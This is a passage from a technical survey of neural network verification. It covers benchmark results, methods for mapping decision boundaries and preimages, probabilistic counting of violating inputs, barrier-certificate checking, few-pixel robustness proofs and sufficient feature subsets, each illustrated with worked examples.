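| ACAS Xu | 186 | 139 + 47 | 54 + 38 |
| Sentence classification (safenlp) | 1,080 | 418 + 662 | 161 + 662 |
| Malware classification (malbeware) | 150 | 121 + 29 | 120 + 29 |
| Photographs (cifar100) | 200 | 127 + 33 | 0 + 33 |
| Photographs (tinyimagenet) | 200 | 139 + 38 | 0 + 35 |
| Challenging certified training | 60 | 27 + 11 | 0 + 11 |
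| All 24 regular benchmarks | 3,373 | 1,982 + 1,182 | 544 + 1,007 |

SuperSimple found 85% as many violations as the winner but only 27% as many proofs. On the two sets of photographs, it found nearly all the violations that the winner found but produced no proofs. Branch and bound therefore matters mostly for proofs. Some of the difference may come from hardware, since SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor.

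The 46% also depends heavily on one benchmark. More than half of the problems SuperSimple solved (823) are in safenlp, whose networks have a single hidden layer of 128 neurons. On the other benchmarks, SuperSimple solved 32% of the problems and α,β-CROWN solved 91%. The malware benchmark no longer distinguishes the best verifiers from a simple one.

The competition also had an extended track, with another 245 problems in six benchmarks that fewer than half of the participants had voted to include. α,β-CROWN solved all 245 problems in this track, which had its own ranking and is not included in the totals above.

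Three tools solved every ACAS Xu problem within the time limit, including property 7, which Katz and colleagues had left open. But the success rates do not carry over to an arbitrary network, because participants propose many of the benchmarks, vote on which to include, and can tune their tools to them.

The "challenging certified training" benchmark shows some of what remains hard. Its six networks classify small photographs and were trained in ways meant to make proofs easier. The benchmark's proposer ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness problems for these networks, and 2,994 were still unsolved after 1,000 seconds each. A wide seven-layer network had the most timeouts, with 14% of its problems unsolved.

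## Mapping the whole boundary

A verifier can prove that a region contains no crossing, or find the distance to the nearest one, without describing the rest of the boundary. A map describes all of it, so it takes the most computation of the four answers. Many methods therefore approximate the map or compute only the part that someone needs.

### Why a map costs more than a point

With d inputs, the boundary is a surface of d − 1 dimensions, such as a line in a square when d = 2. Suppose every input ranges from 0 to 1 and we want to locate the boundary to within r. Covering the boundary takes on the order of (1/r)^(d−1) cells of side r, while bisection finds a single crossing in about log2(1/r) runs. The bisection figures in the table use the domain's longest diagonal.

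| Inputs | One crossing, r = 0.01 | Boundary, r = 0.1 | Boundary, r = 0.01 | Whole domain, r = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 runs | 10 cells | 100 cells | 10^4 cells |
| 5 | 8 runs | 10^4 cells | 10^8 cells | 10^10 cells |
| 10 | 9 runs | 10^9 cells | 10^18 cells | 10^20 cells |

In the worked example, the boundary crosses each of the 100 rows of cells once, so it occupies 100 of the 10,000 cells. A boundary that folds back on itself occupies more.

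*Safety Verification for Neural Networks Based on Set-boundary Analysis* (Liang, Ren and colleagues, 2022) similarly reduces the work by checking a different surface, the edge of the input domain. If the network never gives two different inputs the same output and the safe set has no holes, checking the edge is enough to show that every output is safe. In the paper's two-input example, covering the edge took 400 cells, compared with 10,000 for the whole square.

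For a ReLU network we can avoid cells, because the boundary consists of flat pieces that we can compute exactly. The amount of computation then depends on the number of pieces, not on r.

### Exact maps of ReLU networks

The direct method goes through every linear region:

1. List the activation patterns that occur, one layer at a time.
2. For each pattern, write down the inequalities that define its region and the linear formula for g.
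3. Solve a linear program to find out whether any point in the region has g = 0.
4. If one does, keep the piece, which consists of the region's inequalities and the equation g = 0.

In the worked example, g is 0.5 throughout the left triangle, so that triangle's linear program has no solution. The other three triangles each contribute one piece of the boundary. Replacing g = 0 with g > 0 in step 4 gives the parts of the domain where the property holds, as a list of polytopes (bounded shapes with flat sides).

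Mapping the whole boundary soon becomes slow. In *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2026) ran an exact method on the networks of VCAS, a small benchmark for aircraft collision avoidance. It took 6,352 seconds per network on average and returned 131 polytopes.

The number of pieces in a typical boundary may be far below the worst case. Tseran and Montúfar (2021), in *On the Expected Complexity of Maxout Networks*, prove an upper bound on the average number of pieces for random maxout networks, whose units each output the largest of several weighted sums.

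### Building part of a map from known inputs

A search can also start from a known input. Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019), in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, take an input that satisfies the property and record its activation pattern. All inputs with that pattern share the same formula for the output. Those that satisfy the property under this formula therefore form a convex region where the property certainly holds. In the worked example, the input (0.5, 0.1) gives the part of the bottom triangle where x1 − x2 is below 0.5.

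If the property holds for the entire pattern, the method tries to enlarge the region by dropping neurons from the pattern and using a verifier to check whether the property still holds. In one of the paper's examples, the network has two inputs and two hidden layers of two neurons each. Fixing one first-layer neuron as on and the other as off is enough to guarantee the predicted class, so the pattern doesn't need to include the second layer. The resulting region is x1 − x2 > 0 and x1 + x2 ≤ 0.

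The union of all these regions would be a complete map of where the property holds, but Gopinath and colleagues caution that it may take too much computation to find. A region based on a full pattern may also contain little more than the starting input and its close neighbors. They therefore also use patterns that fix neurons in only one hidden layer, each of which covers a union of convex regions.

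The method cannot drop any neurons when the boundary cuts through the starting pattern, as it does in the bottom triangle. Dingliwal and colleagues found this for 53 of 127 starting inputs on a network that predicts diabetes. Their version drops neurons as long as the margin never falls more than ε below the original formula, then keeps only the inputs where that formula gives at least ε. The resulting regions contained more training examples than the old ones for 50 of the 127 starting inputs, equally many for 41, and fewer for the other 36.

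That network has 22 hidden neurons and therefore about 4.2 million possible patterns, but its training data produced only 127 of them. A map built from data can therefore be small, but it gives no information about patterns the data didn't produce.

### Following the boundary from region to region

Most linear regions of a network may lie away from the boundary, and traversal skips them. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *SEEV*, use this procedure:

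1. Draw a line between an input with a positive margin and one with a negative margin. It contains a crossing, and the region around that crossing is the starting region.
2. Switch one neuron in the region's pattern on or off to get the pattern of a possible neighbor. Do this for every neuron.
3. Use linear programs to check that the neighbor exists and that the boundary passes through it.
4. Put the neighbors that pass into a queue, and repeat from step 2 with the next region in the queue until it is empty.

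In the worked example, the traversal starts in the right triangle, which contains the crossing at (0.75, 0.5). Switching either neuron leads to the top or the bottom triangle, and both contain a piece of the boundary. The left triangle borders both, but g is never zero there, so the traversal stops.

Traversal saves nothing here, because it still has to test the left triangle. It saves a lot on one of the networks Zhang and colleagues tested, which has three inputs and a single hidden layer of 128 neurons. The neurons' 128 planes can cut the input space into as many as 349,633 regions. The boundary passed through 5,778 of them, and finding and checking these took 20.6 seconds. Each boundary region still requires a test for every neuron, so an ACAS Xu network would require up to 300 tests per region.

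Traversal finds only the connected piece of the boundary where it starts. If the violations form two separate regions, a search that starts on the edge of one never reaches the other. Zhang and colleagues repeat the procedure for each connected part of the known safe and unsafe sets, but the network may have a region of violations that nobody knows about. Finding a starting point on its edge is as hard as finding a first violation, and only a proof can show that no undiscovered regions remain.

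Some searches leave this gap to save time. Munakata, Urban and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying Attention Robustness of Deep Neural Networks against Semantic Perturbations*, study how far one can darken, shift or partly cover an image before its label changes. They traverse every region for small networks. For larger ones, they follow only the outermost boundary of the area reachable from the original image without changing the label. This area may surround "enclaves" where the label is wrong, so following the outermost boundary does not prove that everything inside it is safe.

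Traversal can also check properties of a network's gradient, which is constant within each linear region. Munakata and colleagues use traversal to find where a saliency map, an image of how strongly each pixel affects the output, changes by more than a set amount. Because the gradient changes abruptly between regions, the boundary of this kind of property can run along the folds between them.

### Inner and outer polytopes

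When there are too many exact pieces, we can trap the boundary between two simpler shapes. The preimage of a condition is the set of all inputs whose outputs satisfy it. The preimage of g > 0 is therefore the part of the domain where the property holds. Linear bounds on g, like those that verifiers use, approximate it from both sides:

- Wherever the lower bound is positive, the property holds. These inputs form an inner polytope, which lies entirely within the preimage.
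- Wherever the upper bound is zero or negative, the property fails. The remaining inputs form an outer polytope, which contains the whole preimage.

On the unit square, both neurons' sums range from −1 to 1, and the linear bounds are

−x1 ≤ g ≤ 1.5 − 2·x1

The lower bound is never positive, so the inner polytope is empty. The upper bound gives the outer polytope x1 < 0.75, whose area is 0.75. The preimage's area is 11/16, or 0.6875, so the outer polytope is about 1.09 times as large as the preimage.

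Branch and bound improves the approximation by splitting on neurons. Suppose we first split on the neuron x1 − x2. Where it is off, the lower bound is (1 − x1 − x2)/2, which is positive throughout the left triangle. Where it is on, the bound is 0.5 − 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2, which is positive in a small triangle with corners (0, 0), (1/3, 0) and (1/2, 1/2). Next, we split on the other neuron in the half where x1 − x2 is off, because more of the preimage is still missing there.

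| Splits so far | Area of inner polytopes | Share of the preimage |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0% |
| x1 − x2 | 0.333 | 48% |
| also x1 + x2 − 1, where x1 − x2 is off | 0.521 | 76% |
| also x1 + x2 − 1, where x1 − x2 is on | 0.6875 | 100% |

The search stops when this share, the coverage, reaches a target. With a target of 75%, it would stop at the third row. In a real network we don't know the preimage's volume, so the search estimates coverage from random samples. Every input in an inner polytope still provably satisfies the property.

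### A faster search for polytopes

The program PREMAP follows this scheme, and *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2025) presents a faster version, PREMAP2. Both programs adjust the slopes of the linear bounds to make each polytope as large as possible, whereas a verifier adjusts them to raise the lowest bound.

PREMAP splits on the neuron that divides the samples most evenly. PREMAP2 instead estimates how much each neuron's relaxation loosens the bounds and splits on the one that loosens them most. It also draws new samples when a part has too few left, and skips the slow bound computations for some parts. For example, an inner approximation can leave out a part where none of the samples satisfy the property. This can only reduce the coverage, so the polytopes remain correct. When Björklund and colleagues switched off one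 improvement at a time, the new way of choosing neurons mattered most, and skipping bound computations also helped a lot. A further change, which uses each split to tighten the bounds in earlier layers, had little effect.

They compared the two versions on small networks that control simulated vehicles and machines. For the three hardest tasks, the target was 75% coverage within ten minutes:

| Task | PREMAP | PREMAP2 |
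|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 27% after 600 s | 78% after 21 s |
| Lunarlander | 49% after 600 s | 75% after 30 s |
| Dubinsrejoin | 0% after 600 s | 47% after 596 s |

Both programs split only on neurons in this test, which puts PREMAP at a disadvantage. Marzari and colleagues ran PREMAP on the same Cartpole task and reached 75.5% coverage in 32 seconds, apparently because their run split on inputs.

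Splitting on neurons pays off when many inputs vary. Björklund and colleagues took photographs of traffic signs, 32 by 32 pixels in size, and allowed a patch of between 3 by 3 and 6 by 6 pixels to take any colors. The target was an inner approximation with 90% coverage within ten minutes. They also tested ProbSpec, which splits only on inputs. The table gives the share of problems on which each program reached the target:

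| Network | PREMAP | PREMAP2 | ProbSpec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 50% | 85% | 29% |
| Convolutional | 36% | 70% | 13% |

The convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image, has fewer parameters but far more neurons, with 28,800 in its first layer alone.

Inner and outer polytopes together map the boundary, leaving an undecided band around it. Björklund and colleagues computed both for a network with two inputs and 400 hidden neurons that detects outliers. An inner approximation covering 90% of the preimage took 6.9 seconds, and an outer one at most 1.1 times the size of the preimage took 2.9 seconds. The two approximations classify every input as a proven non-outlier, a proven outlier or undecided.

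With these targets, a search can miss rare violations. If 1% of the domain violates the property, the whole domain is only 1.01 times the size of the preimage, so a search for an outer polytope stops immediately without locating any violations. Something similar happened in many of the patch tests, because most patches did not change the label. To locate rare violations, we should instead approximate the preimage of g ≤ 0, so that coverage measures how much of the violating region has been found.

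### Boxes that are probably correct

RF-ProVe, the method that Marzari and colleagues propose, gives up proof in exchange for speed. It uses decision trees, which divide the domain into boxes by repeatedly comparing one input with a threshold:

1. Draw 20,000 random inputs and check the property on each.
2. Train many shallow decision trees on random selections of these samples. Keep the boxes in which every sample satisfies the property.
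3. Draw n new inputs in each box, and discard the box if any of them violates the property.
4. Estimate the coverage with fresh samples, and stop when it reaches the target.

The number n comes from the same formula as in random sampling. If less than a fraction R of a box satisfies the property, the box passes with probability below R^n. Setting R^n = δ gives n = ln δ / ln R. Marzari and colleagues chose R = 0.995 and δ = 0.001, so n is 1,379. A box with more than 0.5% violations therefore has less than one chance in a thousand of passing.

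This confidence applies to one box at a time. If the trees produce 1,024 boxes and we want 99.9% confidence in all of them together, δ must be 1,024 times smaller, which roughly doubles n to 2,761. RF-ProVe also skips step 3 for boxes that already contain n training samples. This weakens the guarantee, because the trees selected those boxes for having no violations among the same samples.

The theorem on coverage requires many more samples than the tests used. It assumes that the preimage is a union of boxes that are not too thin, and that every small cell in them contains enough training samples. With trees of depth 5, as in the tests, the cells have sides of length 1/32. For four inputs, the theorem would then require more than 1.4 billion samples, while the tests used 20,000. The reported coverage is therefore an estimate from samples, as it is for PREMAP.

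The target on both of these tasks was 90% coverage:

| Method | VCAS | Dubinsrejoin |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 131 polytopes, 100%, 6,352 s | too large to run |
| PREMAP | 15 polytopes, 90.8%, 12.8 s | 1,002 polytopes, 78.7%, 656 s |
| ε-ProVe | 122 boxes, 90.5%, 0.65 s | 4,929 boxes, 85.0%, 260 s |
| RF-ProVe | 15 boxes, 90.5%, 0.3 s | 136 boxes, 90.1%, 66 s |

ε-ProVe is an earlier probabilistic method that uses a single tree. It was faster than RF-ProVe on Cartpole and Lunarlander but returned more boxes, for instance 440 instead of 42 on Lunarlander.

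About 0.3% of the volume of RF-ProVe's boxes for Dubinsrejoin violated the property. Without the retesting in step 3, the figure was 3.4%. Even 0.3% may be too much if an adversary chooses the inputs.

### Bounding the share of violating inputs

Sometimes we only need the share of the input region that violates the property. Marzari and colleagues describe an exact counter for this in their 2023 paper on #P-completeness. It uses a verifier to check whether the property holds everywhere in a box, and then whether it fails everywhere. If neither is true, it cuts the box in half and repeats the checks on each half. The undecided boxes are the ones the boundary passes through. Halving their sides can multiply their number by about 2^(d−1), the growth rate for a surface given at the start of this section.

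CountingProVe, from the same paper, avoids most of these boxes by following random paths:

1. Sample some violations and find their median along one input. Cut the domain there.
2. Keep one of the two parts, chosen by a fair coin toss, and discard the other.
3. Repeat until the remaining part is small enough for the exact counter. Call the number of cuts s.
4. Multiply the violating volume in that part by 2^s, divide by the volume of the whole domain, and reduce the result slightly by multiplying it by 2^(−β).
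5. Repeat the whole procedure t times and report the smallest result as a lower bound.

Each violation survives s coin tosses with probability 2^(−s), so multiplying by 2^s gives the true share on average, wherever the cuts are. The reduction in step 4 lowers this average to 2^(−β) times the true share. A quantity that is never negative exceeds its average by a factor of 2^β with probability at most 2^(−β), so one run gives too high a result with at most that probability. The reported bound is too high only if all t runs are too high, which has probability at most 2^(−βt). With β = 0.02 and t = 350, that is 2^(−7), or about 0.8%.

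In the worked example, a cut at x2 = 0.5 leaves half of the violations on each side. Either part gives 5/16, which becomes 30.8% after the reduction. A cut at x1 = 0.5 puts every violation on the right, so a run gives 0 if it keeps the left part and 61.6% if it keeps the right. The smallest of many runs would almost certainly be 0, a correct but useless lower bound. Cutting at the median of the violations avoids this. Cut placement affects how close the bound is, but not the probability that it is correct.

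We get an upper bound by applying the same procedure to the inputs that satisfy the property and subtracting the result from 1. With perfect cuts, the example's interval would be 30.8% to 32.2%.

The 99% confidence refers to the coin tosses, since the violating share is a fixed number. At most about 1 in 128 runs of the whole procedure would give a lower bound above that share, and at most about 1 in 128 would give an upper bound below it. Marzari and colleagues state at least 99% confidence for the whole interval, but adding the two chances of error gives at least 98.4%.

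On one ACAS Xu network, between 2.35% and 5.22% of inputs violated property 2, and the calculation took four hours. On a network with ten inputs, the violating share was between 74.25% and 77.23%, and the calculation took five hours. The exact counter did not finish either calculation within a day.

Plain sampling would have been much faster here. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 13,000 random inputs give an interval as narrow as the one for the ACAS Xu network, with 99% confidence, and running them takes seconds at most. CountingProVe may have an advantage when violations are so rare that random samples contain none, because its last step uses a verifier. But it would then have few or no sampled violations to guide its cuts, so the lower bound might be poor.

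### Checking a safety certificate on its own boundary

SEEV verifies neural control barrier functions, which requires finding a boundary but not computing volumes. A neural control barrier function is a network b that certifies a controller as safe. The states with b ≥ 0 form a set that the system should never leave. The certificate is valid if this set contains no unsafe states and if, at every point on its boundary, some permitted control action keeps the system from leaving. A system that moves continuously can leave the set only through its boundary, so the control condition needs checking only there.

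After the traversal, SEEV checks each flat piece of the boundary. It also checks the hinges, where pieces meet, because the gradient changes abruptly there. It tries simple tests first and uses a slower exact solver only if they fail.

The system with the most inputs had eight, and its network had four layers of 16 neurons. The boundary passed through 3,984 regions, and SEEV took 22.4 seconds to verify it. An earlier exact method and two general-purpose solvers had not finished after three hours. For a spacecraft docking problem with six inputs and 4,918 boundary regions, SEEV took 60 seconds and the earlier method took 299.

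Zhang and colleagues also train the network to have fewer boundary regions by penalizing differences between the activation patterns of nearby training points where b is close to zero. On one spacecraft network, the penalty reduced the number of boundary regions from over 6,000 to 627 without shrinking the certified set. On one obstacle-avoidance network, the strongest penalty reduced the number from 40 to 13 but also shrank the certified set by about 6%.

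The number of neurons alone doesn't determine how much computation the search takes. The spacecraft network with 6,000 boundary regions had four layers of eight neurons. Arranging the same 32 neurons in two layers of 16 gave 204,175 regions with a weak penalty and 13,930 with the strongest. Without the penalty, verification timed out.

### Training on enumerated unsafe regions

An approximate map can also help train a certificate. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (Clement, Pierro and colleagues, 2026) covers systems that move in discrete steps. Such a system can jump across a boundary in one step, so checking the boundary alone is not enough. The certificate is a network V, and every state with V ≤ 0 must be safe and lead to another state with V ≤ 0.

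An earlier method finds individual violations of these conditions with PGD, retrains the network on them, and calls a verifier when PGD finds no more. Clement and colleagues replace PGD with an enumeration of unsafe regions based on RF-ProVe. They draw training examples from all the regions found and check each example before using it, so a badly placed region only wastes some samples. They still use a verifier for the final proof.

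The table shows the total time and the percentage of truly safe starting states that each certificate covered, as estimated by simulation. All figures are averages over three runs.

| Task | State dimensions | Covered, PGD | Covered, enumeration | Time, PGD | Time, enumeration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 96.9% | 97.4% | 219 s | 108 s |
| Unicycle | 3 | 94.3% | 94.6% | 5,793 s | 1,287 s |
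| Model racing car | 4 | no certificate | 61.6% | timeout | 1,729 s |
| Cart Pole | 4 | 45.9% | 45.0% | 8,326 s | 1,970 s |
| Robot arm | 6 | 49.0% | 69.9% | 7,955 s | 1,732 s |

Enumeration was faster on every task, although the times for PGD varied widely between runs. Enumeration covered slightly less on Cart Pole, where the unsafe region is curved and boxes fit it poorly. To test whether the regions helped, Clement and colleagues replaced them with uniform random samples. On the robot arm, training with random samples had produced no certificate after 5,000 iterations, while training with enumeration produced one after about 2,100.

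The verifier works with a neural network model of how the system moves, so the proof applies to the real system only as far as that model is accurate.

### Comparing what the methods return

| Method | Returns | Guarantee | Most inputs tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEEV's traversal | every linear region along a connected piece of the boundary | exact, but separate pieces need their own starting points | 8 |
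| PREMAP2 | inner or outer polytopes | polytopes proved, coverage estimated | patches of up to 36 pixels |
| RF-ProVe | boxes where the property mostly holds | chosen error limit and confidence for each retested box, coverage estimated | 30 |
| Exact counter | the violating share | exact for rounded inputs | 2 (timed out at 5) |
| CountingProVe | an interval for the violating share | each bound correct with at least 99% probability | 10 |
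| Enumeration-guided training | a safety certificate | proof by a separate verifier | 6 |

The last column is only a rough guide to what each method can handle. RF-ProVe's tests with 30 inputs used synthetic data and allowed an error of 5% instead of 0.5%. PREMAP2's largest patches have more varying inputs than any other test in the table, but the property holds for nearly all of them, which makes high coverage easier to reach than if the boundary ran through the middle of the domain.

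## Searching only some of the input features

The methods so far let every input vary. Varying only some inputs and holding the rest at known values reduces the computation each method needs, because the region counts and the difficulty of the problem grow quickly with the number of inputs, as described above. A violation found this way still violates the full property, because it is an input in the domain, but a proof covers only the slice, meaning the inputs that share the fixed values.

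Fixing an input simplifies the network, since its contribution to each first-layer sum becomes a constant. Starting from (0.25, 0.5) in the worked example, we can fix either input:

- With x2 = 0.5, g = 0.5 − 2·ReLU(x1 − 0.5).
- With x1 = 0.25, g = 0.5 − ReLU(0.25 − x2) − ReLU(x2 − 0.75).

| Inputs that vary | Lowest margin | Nearest crossing | Distance (maximum norm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x2 | 0.25 | none | – |
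| x1 | −0.5 | (0.75, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| both | −0.5 | (0.625, 0.125) and (0.625, 0.875) | 0.375 |

Varying x2 alone correctly proves that the property holds whenever x1 is 0.25, but the property fails on 5/16 of the square. Varying x1 alone finds a real crossing but overestimates the critical radius. Searching a slice can never underestimate the radius, because every crossing in the slice is also in the full domain.

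### Two-dimensional slices

A slice with two varying inputs is small enough to map completely and draw. The five inputs of an ACAS Xu network form ten pairs. With 100 values per input, a grid search of all ten slices through one starting point takes 10^5 runs, compared with 10^10 for the full domain. Mapping a slice exactly is also feasible, because it has about 300^2, or 90,000, linear regions by the rough guide of neurons^d, compared with 2.4 × 10^12 for the full domain. The two directions don't have to be input axes. A plane through three photographs, for example, contains all their weighted mixtures.

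Searching two inputs at a time can miss violations that need three or more inputs to change together. For example, suppose three inputs range from 0 to 1 and the margin is g = 2.5 − x1 − x2 − x3. If we start at (0, 0, 0) and vary any two inputs, g never falls below 0.5, but at (1, 1, 1) it is −0.5. Trying several starting points helps. If we fix x3 at a random value and vary the other two, the slice contains a violation whenever x3 is at least 0.5, which is half the time. A single random point violates the property only about 2% of the time.

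Slices can also misrepresent the boundary's shape. On the line x1 = 0.6 in the worked example, the property fails near both ends and holds in between, so the violations seem to form two separate regions. In the full square, they form a single region that connects on the right.

### Random subspaces

We can also choose m random directions instead of input features, and search only the subspace they span. Suppose the boundary near an input is flat and lies at Euclidean distance r, and let n be the unit vector pointing straight at it. The shortest route to the boundary within the subspace follows the projection of n onto the subspace and has length r/p, where p is the length of the projection. For a random m-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space, p² is m/d on average, so p is about √(m/d) and the distance is about r·√(d/m).

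For an image of 784 pixels, this gives:

| Random directions m | Distance to the boundary |
|---|---|
| 784 (the full space) | r |
| 196 | about 2r |
| 49 | about 4r |
| 1 | about 28r |

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, prove bounds of this form. For a two-class linear classifier and m = 250, the distance is between 0.90 and 1.13 times r·√(d/m), with probability above 70%. At the same confidence, the bounds for a single random direction are 0.31 and 33 times r·√d. They are so far apart because one random direction may run almost parallel to the boundary.

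The theorem requires a curved boundary to be smooth and nearly flat. Fawzi and colleagues measure curvature by the largest ball that fits on either side of the boundary and touches it at a given point, using the point where that ball is smallest. With 784 inputs and 49 directions, this ball's radius must be at least about 150 times r. A ReLU network's boundary usually has corners, where no ball fits, so the theorem does not strictly apply to it. The estimates were still very accurate in Fawzi and colleagues' experiments on deep image classifiers.

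A small random subspace still contains crossings fairly close by. With 1% of the dimensions, the nearest crossing is only about 10 times as far away as in the full space, and a change of that size may still be hard to see on a large photograph. But a search within a fixed radius can find no crossing just because the radius is too small for the subspace. With 1% of the dimensions, finding no crossing within 1 proves nothing about the full space and is only weak evidence about distances above 0.1 there.

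The square-root rule does not apply to deliberately chosen subspaces. If a few pixels account for most of the gradient, searching only those pixels finds crossings much closer than the rule predicts.

### Brightness, rotation and camera angle

Adjusting the brightness or camera angle changes many pixels in a coordinated way. We can use a formula to compute the image from a few such parameters, feed that image to the network, and search the parameters instead of the pixels. With three parameters and 100 values of each, a grid search takes a million runs of the network, however many pixels the image has. The earlier study of darkened, shifted and partly covered images searched this way.

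In the worked example, suppose we start from (0.25, 0.5) and add a brightness parameter t to both inputs. For t above 0.125, the margin is 0.75 − 2t, so the crossing is at t = 0.375. This is the point (0.625, 0.875), one of the two nearest crossings in the full square. A search over t alone therefore finds a crossing that changing only one input could not reach.

Changing the brightness changes the image linearly, so it traces a straight line through input space that we can follow exactly. Rotation and camera angle change the image nonlinearly, but a verifier can take a narrow range of angles, compute the lowest and highest value each pixel takes over that range, and check the box formed by these values. The box contains every image in the range, so a proof for the box covers all the angles, including those between grid points. It also contains many images that no angle produces, so the proof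 may fail and the verifier may have to split the range.

A proof of this kind covers only images that the formula can generate. Moving a real camera also changes shadows, reflections and sensor noise, and the proof doesn't cover these changes if the formula leaves them out. A violation found in the domain is a real violation for the network, but it still needs checking because the real camera may not be able to take that image.

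### Every set of k pixels

A few-pixel search allows any k pixels to change to any valid value, so it has to cover every set of k pixels. An image of 784 pixels has about 80 million sets of 3 pixels and 2.4 trillion sets of 5. At 1,000 sets per second, checking them all would take 22 hours for 3 pixels and 77 years for 5.

Verifiers avoid this by proving larger sets. If the property holds however 50 particular pixels change, it also holds for each of the 2.1 million sets of 5 among them. The verifier then needs a collection of large sets that together contain every small one, called a covering design. For seven pixels and sets of 2, these seven triples are enough:

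123, 146, 157, 247, 256, 345, 367

Each of the 21 pairs appears in one triple, so seven proofs replace 21. Covering every set of 5 pixels out of 784 with 50-pixel sets takes at least 1.15 million of them. The verifier Calzone works through such a collection, splits any set whose proof fails into smaller ones, and uses mixed-integer programming when a set is down to k pixels.

The most efficient designs come from finite geometry, but they exist only for certain numbers of pixels, which don't include 784. *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (Shapira, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024) starts from a design for more pixels and deletes the surplus pixels from every set. The resulting sets vary in size but still cover every choice of k pixels. The paper's verifier, CoVerD, was on average 2.8 times as fast as Calzone for 4 pixels and 5.1 times as fast for 5.

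Limiting how many pixels may change also tightens the bounds. A linear lower bound on the margin assigns each pixel a contribution, which is the most that changing the pixel can lower the bound. Suppose the bound is 7.5 at the original image, four pixels have contributions of 4, 3, 2 and 2, and any two of them may change. The lowest possible value is 7.5 − (4 + 3) = 0.5, which is positive and so proves the property. If all four could change, the lowest value would be 7.5 − 11 = −3.5, which doesn't prove it.

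*Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks* (Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) shows that adding up the k largest contributions gives the exact minimum of a linear bound over all k-pixel changes. The smallest convex set containing these changes is the intersection of the box of valid images with a diamond-like polytope. Using the polytope alone gives a looser bound because its corners extend far beyond the box, even though in high dimensions it has almost the same volume as the intersection. The calculation then subtracts k times the largest contribution, which in the example gives 7.5 − 8 = −0.5, so the proof fails. The exact calculation made CoVerD 1.24 to 7.07 times as fast on its hardest benchmarks.

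Deng, He and colleagues (2026), in *FocusBranch*, add another way to split. Their verifier can begin with one bound for all sets at once. If that fails, it considers separately the cases where pixel 1 is among the changed pixels, where pixel 2 is, and so on. Suppose the bound in the example starts at 6.5 instead of 7.5:

1. The bound for all pairs is 6.5 − 7 = −0.5, so it fails.
2. If the third pixel is among the two that change, the worst partner is the first, and the bound is 6.5 − (2 + 4) = 0.5. This settles every pair that contains the third pixel. The same holds for the fourth.
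3. Only the pair of the first and second pixels remains, and it needs a closer check.

FocusBranch can also use covering designs, and it samples cases beforehand to predict which plan will be fastest. On one network with 5 changed pixels, it proved the property for 61 of 70 images, compared with 49 when it could only fix pixels one at a time and 56 when it could only use covering designs.

The table gives totals for networks that classify handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. The totals for 3 pixels also include networks that classify color photographs. The time limit was usually 30 minutes per image.

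| Changed pixels | Sets in a 784-pixel image | Images tested | Proved by FocusBranch | Proved by CoVerD with exact bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8.0 × 10^7 | 954 | 99.8% | 99.6% |
| 4 | 1.6 × 10^10 | 849 | 98.8% | 92.1% |
| 5 | 2.4 × 10^12 | 740 | 86.6% | 50.7% |
| 6 | 3.2 × 10^14 | 646 | 56.8% | 20.3% |

These percentages leave out images for which an attack had already found a violation. With 5 pixels, those made up about 30% of the correctly classified images, so the networks are less robust than they might appear from the table. Part of FocusBranch's advantage comes from processing many cases at once on a graphics processor, which the older tool cannot do.

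A proof for every set of 5 pixels does not cover a tiny change to all 784 pixels. The usual robustness proof covers that, but not a large change to one pixel.

### Which features must stay fixed

We can also ask how many features we have to hold in place to keep the property true. A set of input features is a sufficient feature subset if holding them at their values keeps the property true however the other features vary in the domain. Papers also call it an abductive or sufficient explanation, because those features are enough to guarantee the prediction. A proof that changing any 5 pixels of a 784-pixel image can't change its label is also a proof that any 779 of its pixels are sufficient.

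The set of all features is always sufficient if the property holds at the starting input, so the interest lies in small subsets. Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, distinguish two kinds:

- A minimal subset stops being sufficient if we remove any one of its features.
- A minimum subset has the fewest features of all sufficient subsets.

In the worked example, {x1} is sufficient at (0.25, 0.5), because g stays at or above 0.25 for every value of x2. {x2} is not sufficient, because (1, 0.5) is a violation, and neither is the empty set, so {x1} is both minimal and minimum.

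A minimal subset is not always the minimum, or smallest possible, one. Suppose there are three features, each between 0 and 1, the starting input is (0, 0, 0), and the margin is g = 1.5 − x1 − max(x2, x3). A violation requires a high x1 together with a high x2 or x3. Holding x1 at 0 therefore prevents any violation. Holding both x2 and x3 at 0 also does, but holding only one of them does not. So {x2, x3} is minimal, but the minimum subset is {x1}.

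The answer also depends on the domain. Suppose the inputs in the worked example may vary only within a distance r of (0.25, 0.5), in the maximum norm:

| Distance r | Minimal sufficient subsets |
|---|---|
| below 0.375 | the empty set |
| from 0.375 to just below 0.5 | {x1} and {x2} |
| 0.5 or more | {x1} |

*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher et al., 2025) notes that the classic definition lets the free features take any value, while newer work usually restricts them to a small radius. Subset sizes from the two settings are not comparable.

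### The deletion algorithm

The standard way to find a minimal subset takes one verifier call per feature:

1. Start with every feature fixed.
2. Pick a feature and ask the verifier whether the property still holds when this feature varies along with those already freed.
3. If it does, free the feature for good. Otherwise, keep it fixed.
4. Repeat until every feature has had its turn.

In the worked example, freeing x1 first leads to a violation, so x1 stays fixed. Freeing x2 then succeeds, and the result is {x1}. The result is always minimal. Freeing more features only adds inputs to check, so a feature that the algorithm could not free early on would fail again at the end.

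The order in which features are tested can change the result. In the three-input example, testing x1 first frees it and leads to {x2, x3}, while testing x2 and x3 first leads to {x1}. Bassan and colleagues start with the features to which the output is least sensitive, since these are the most likely to be freed.

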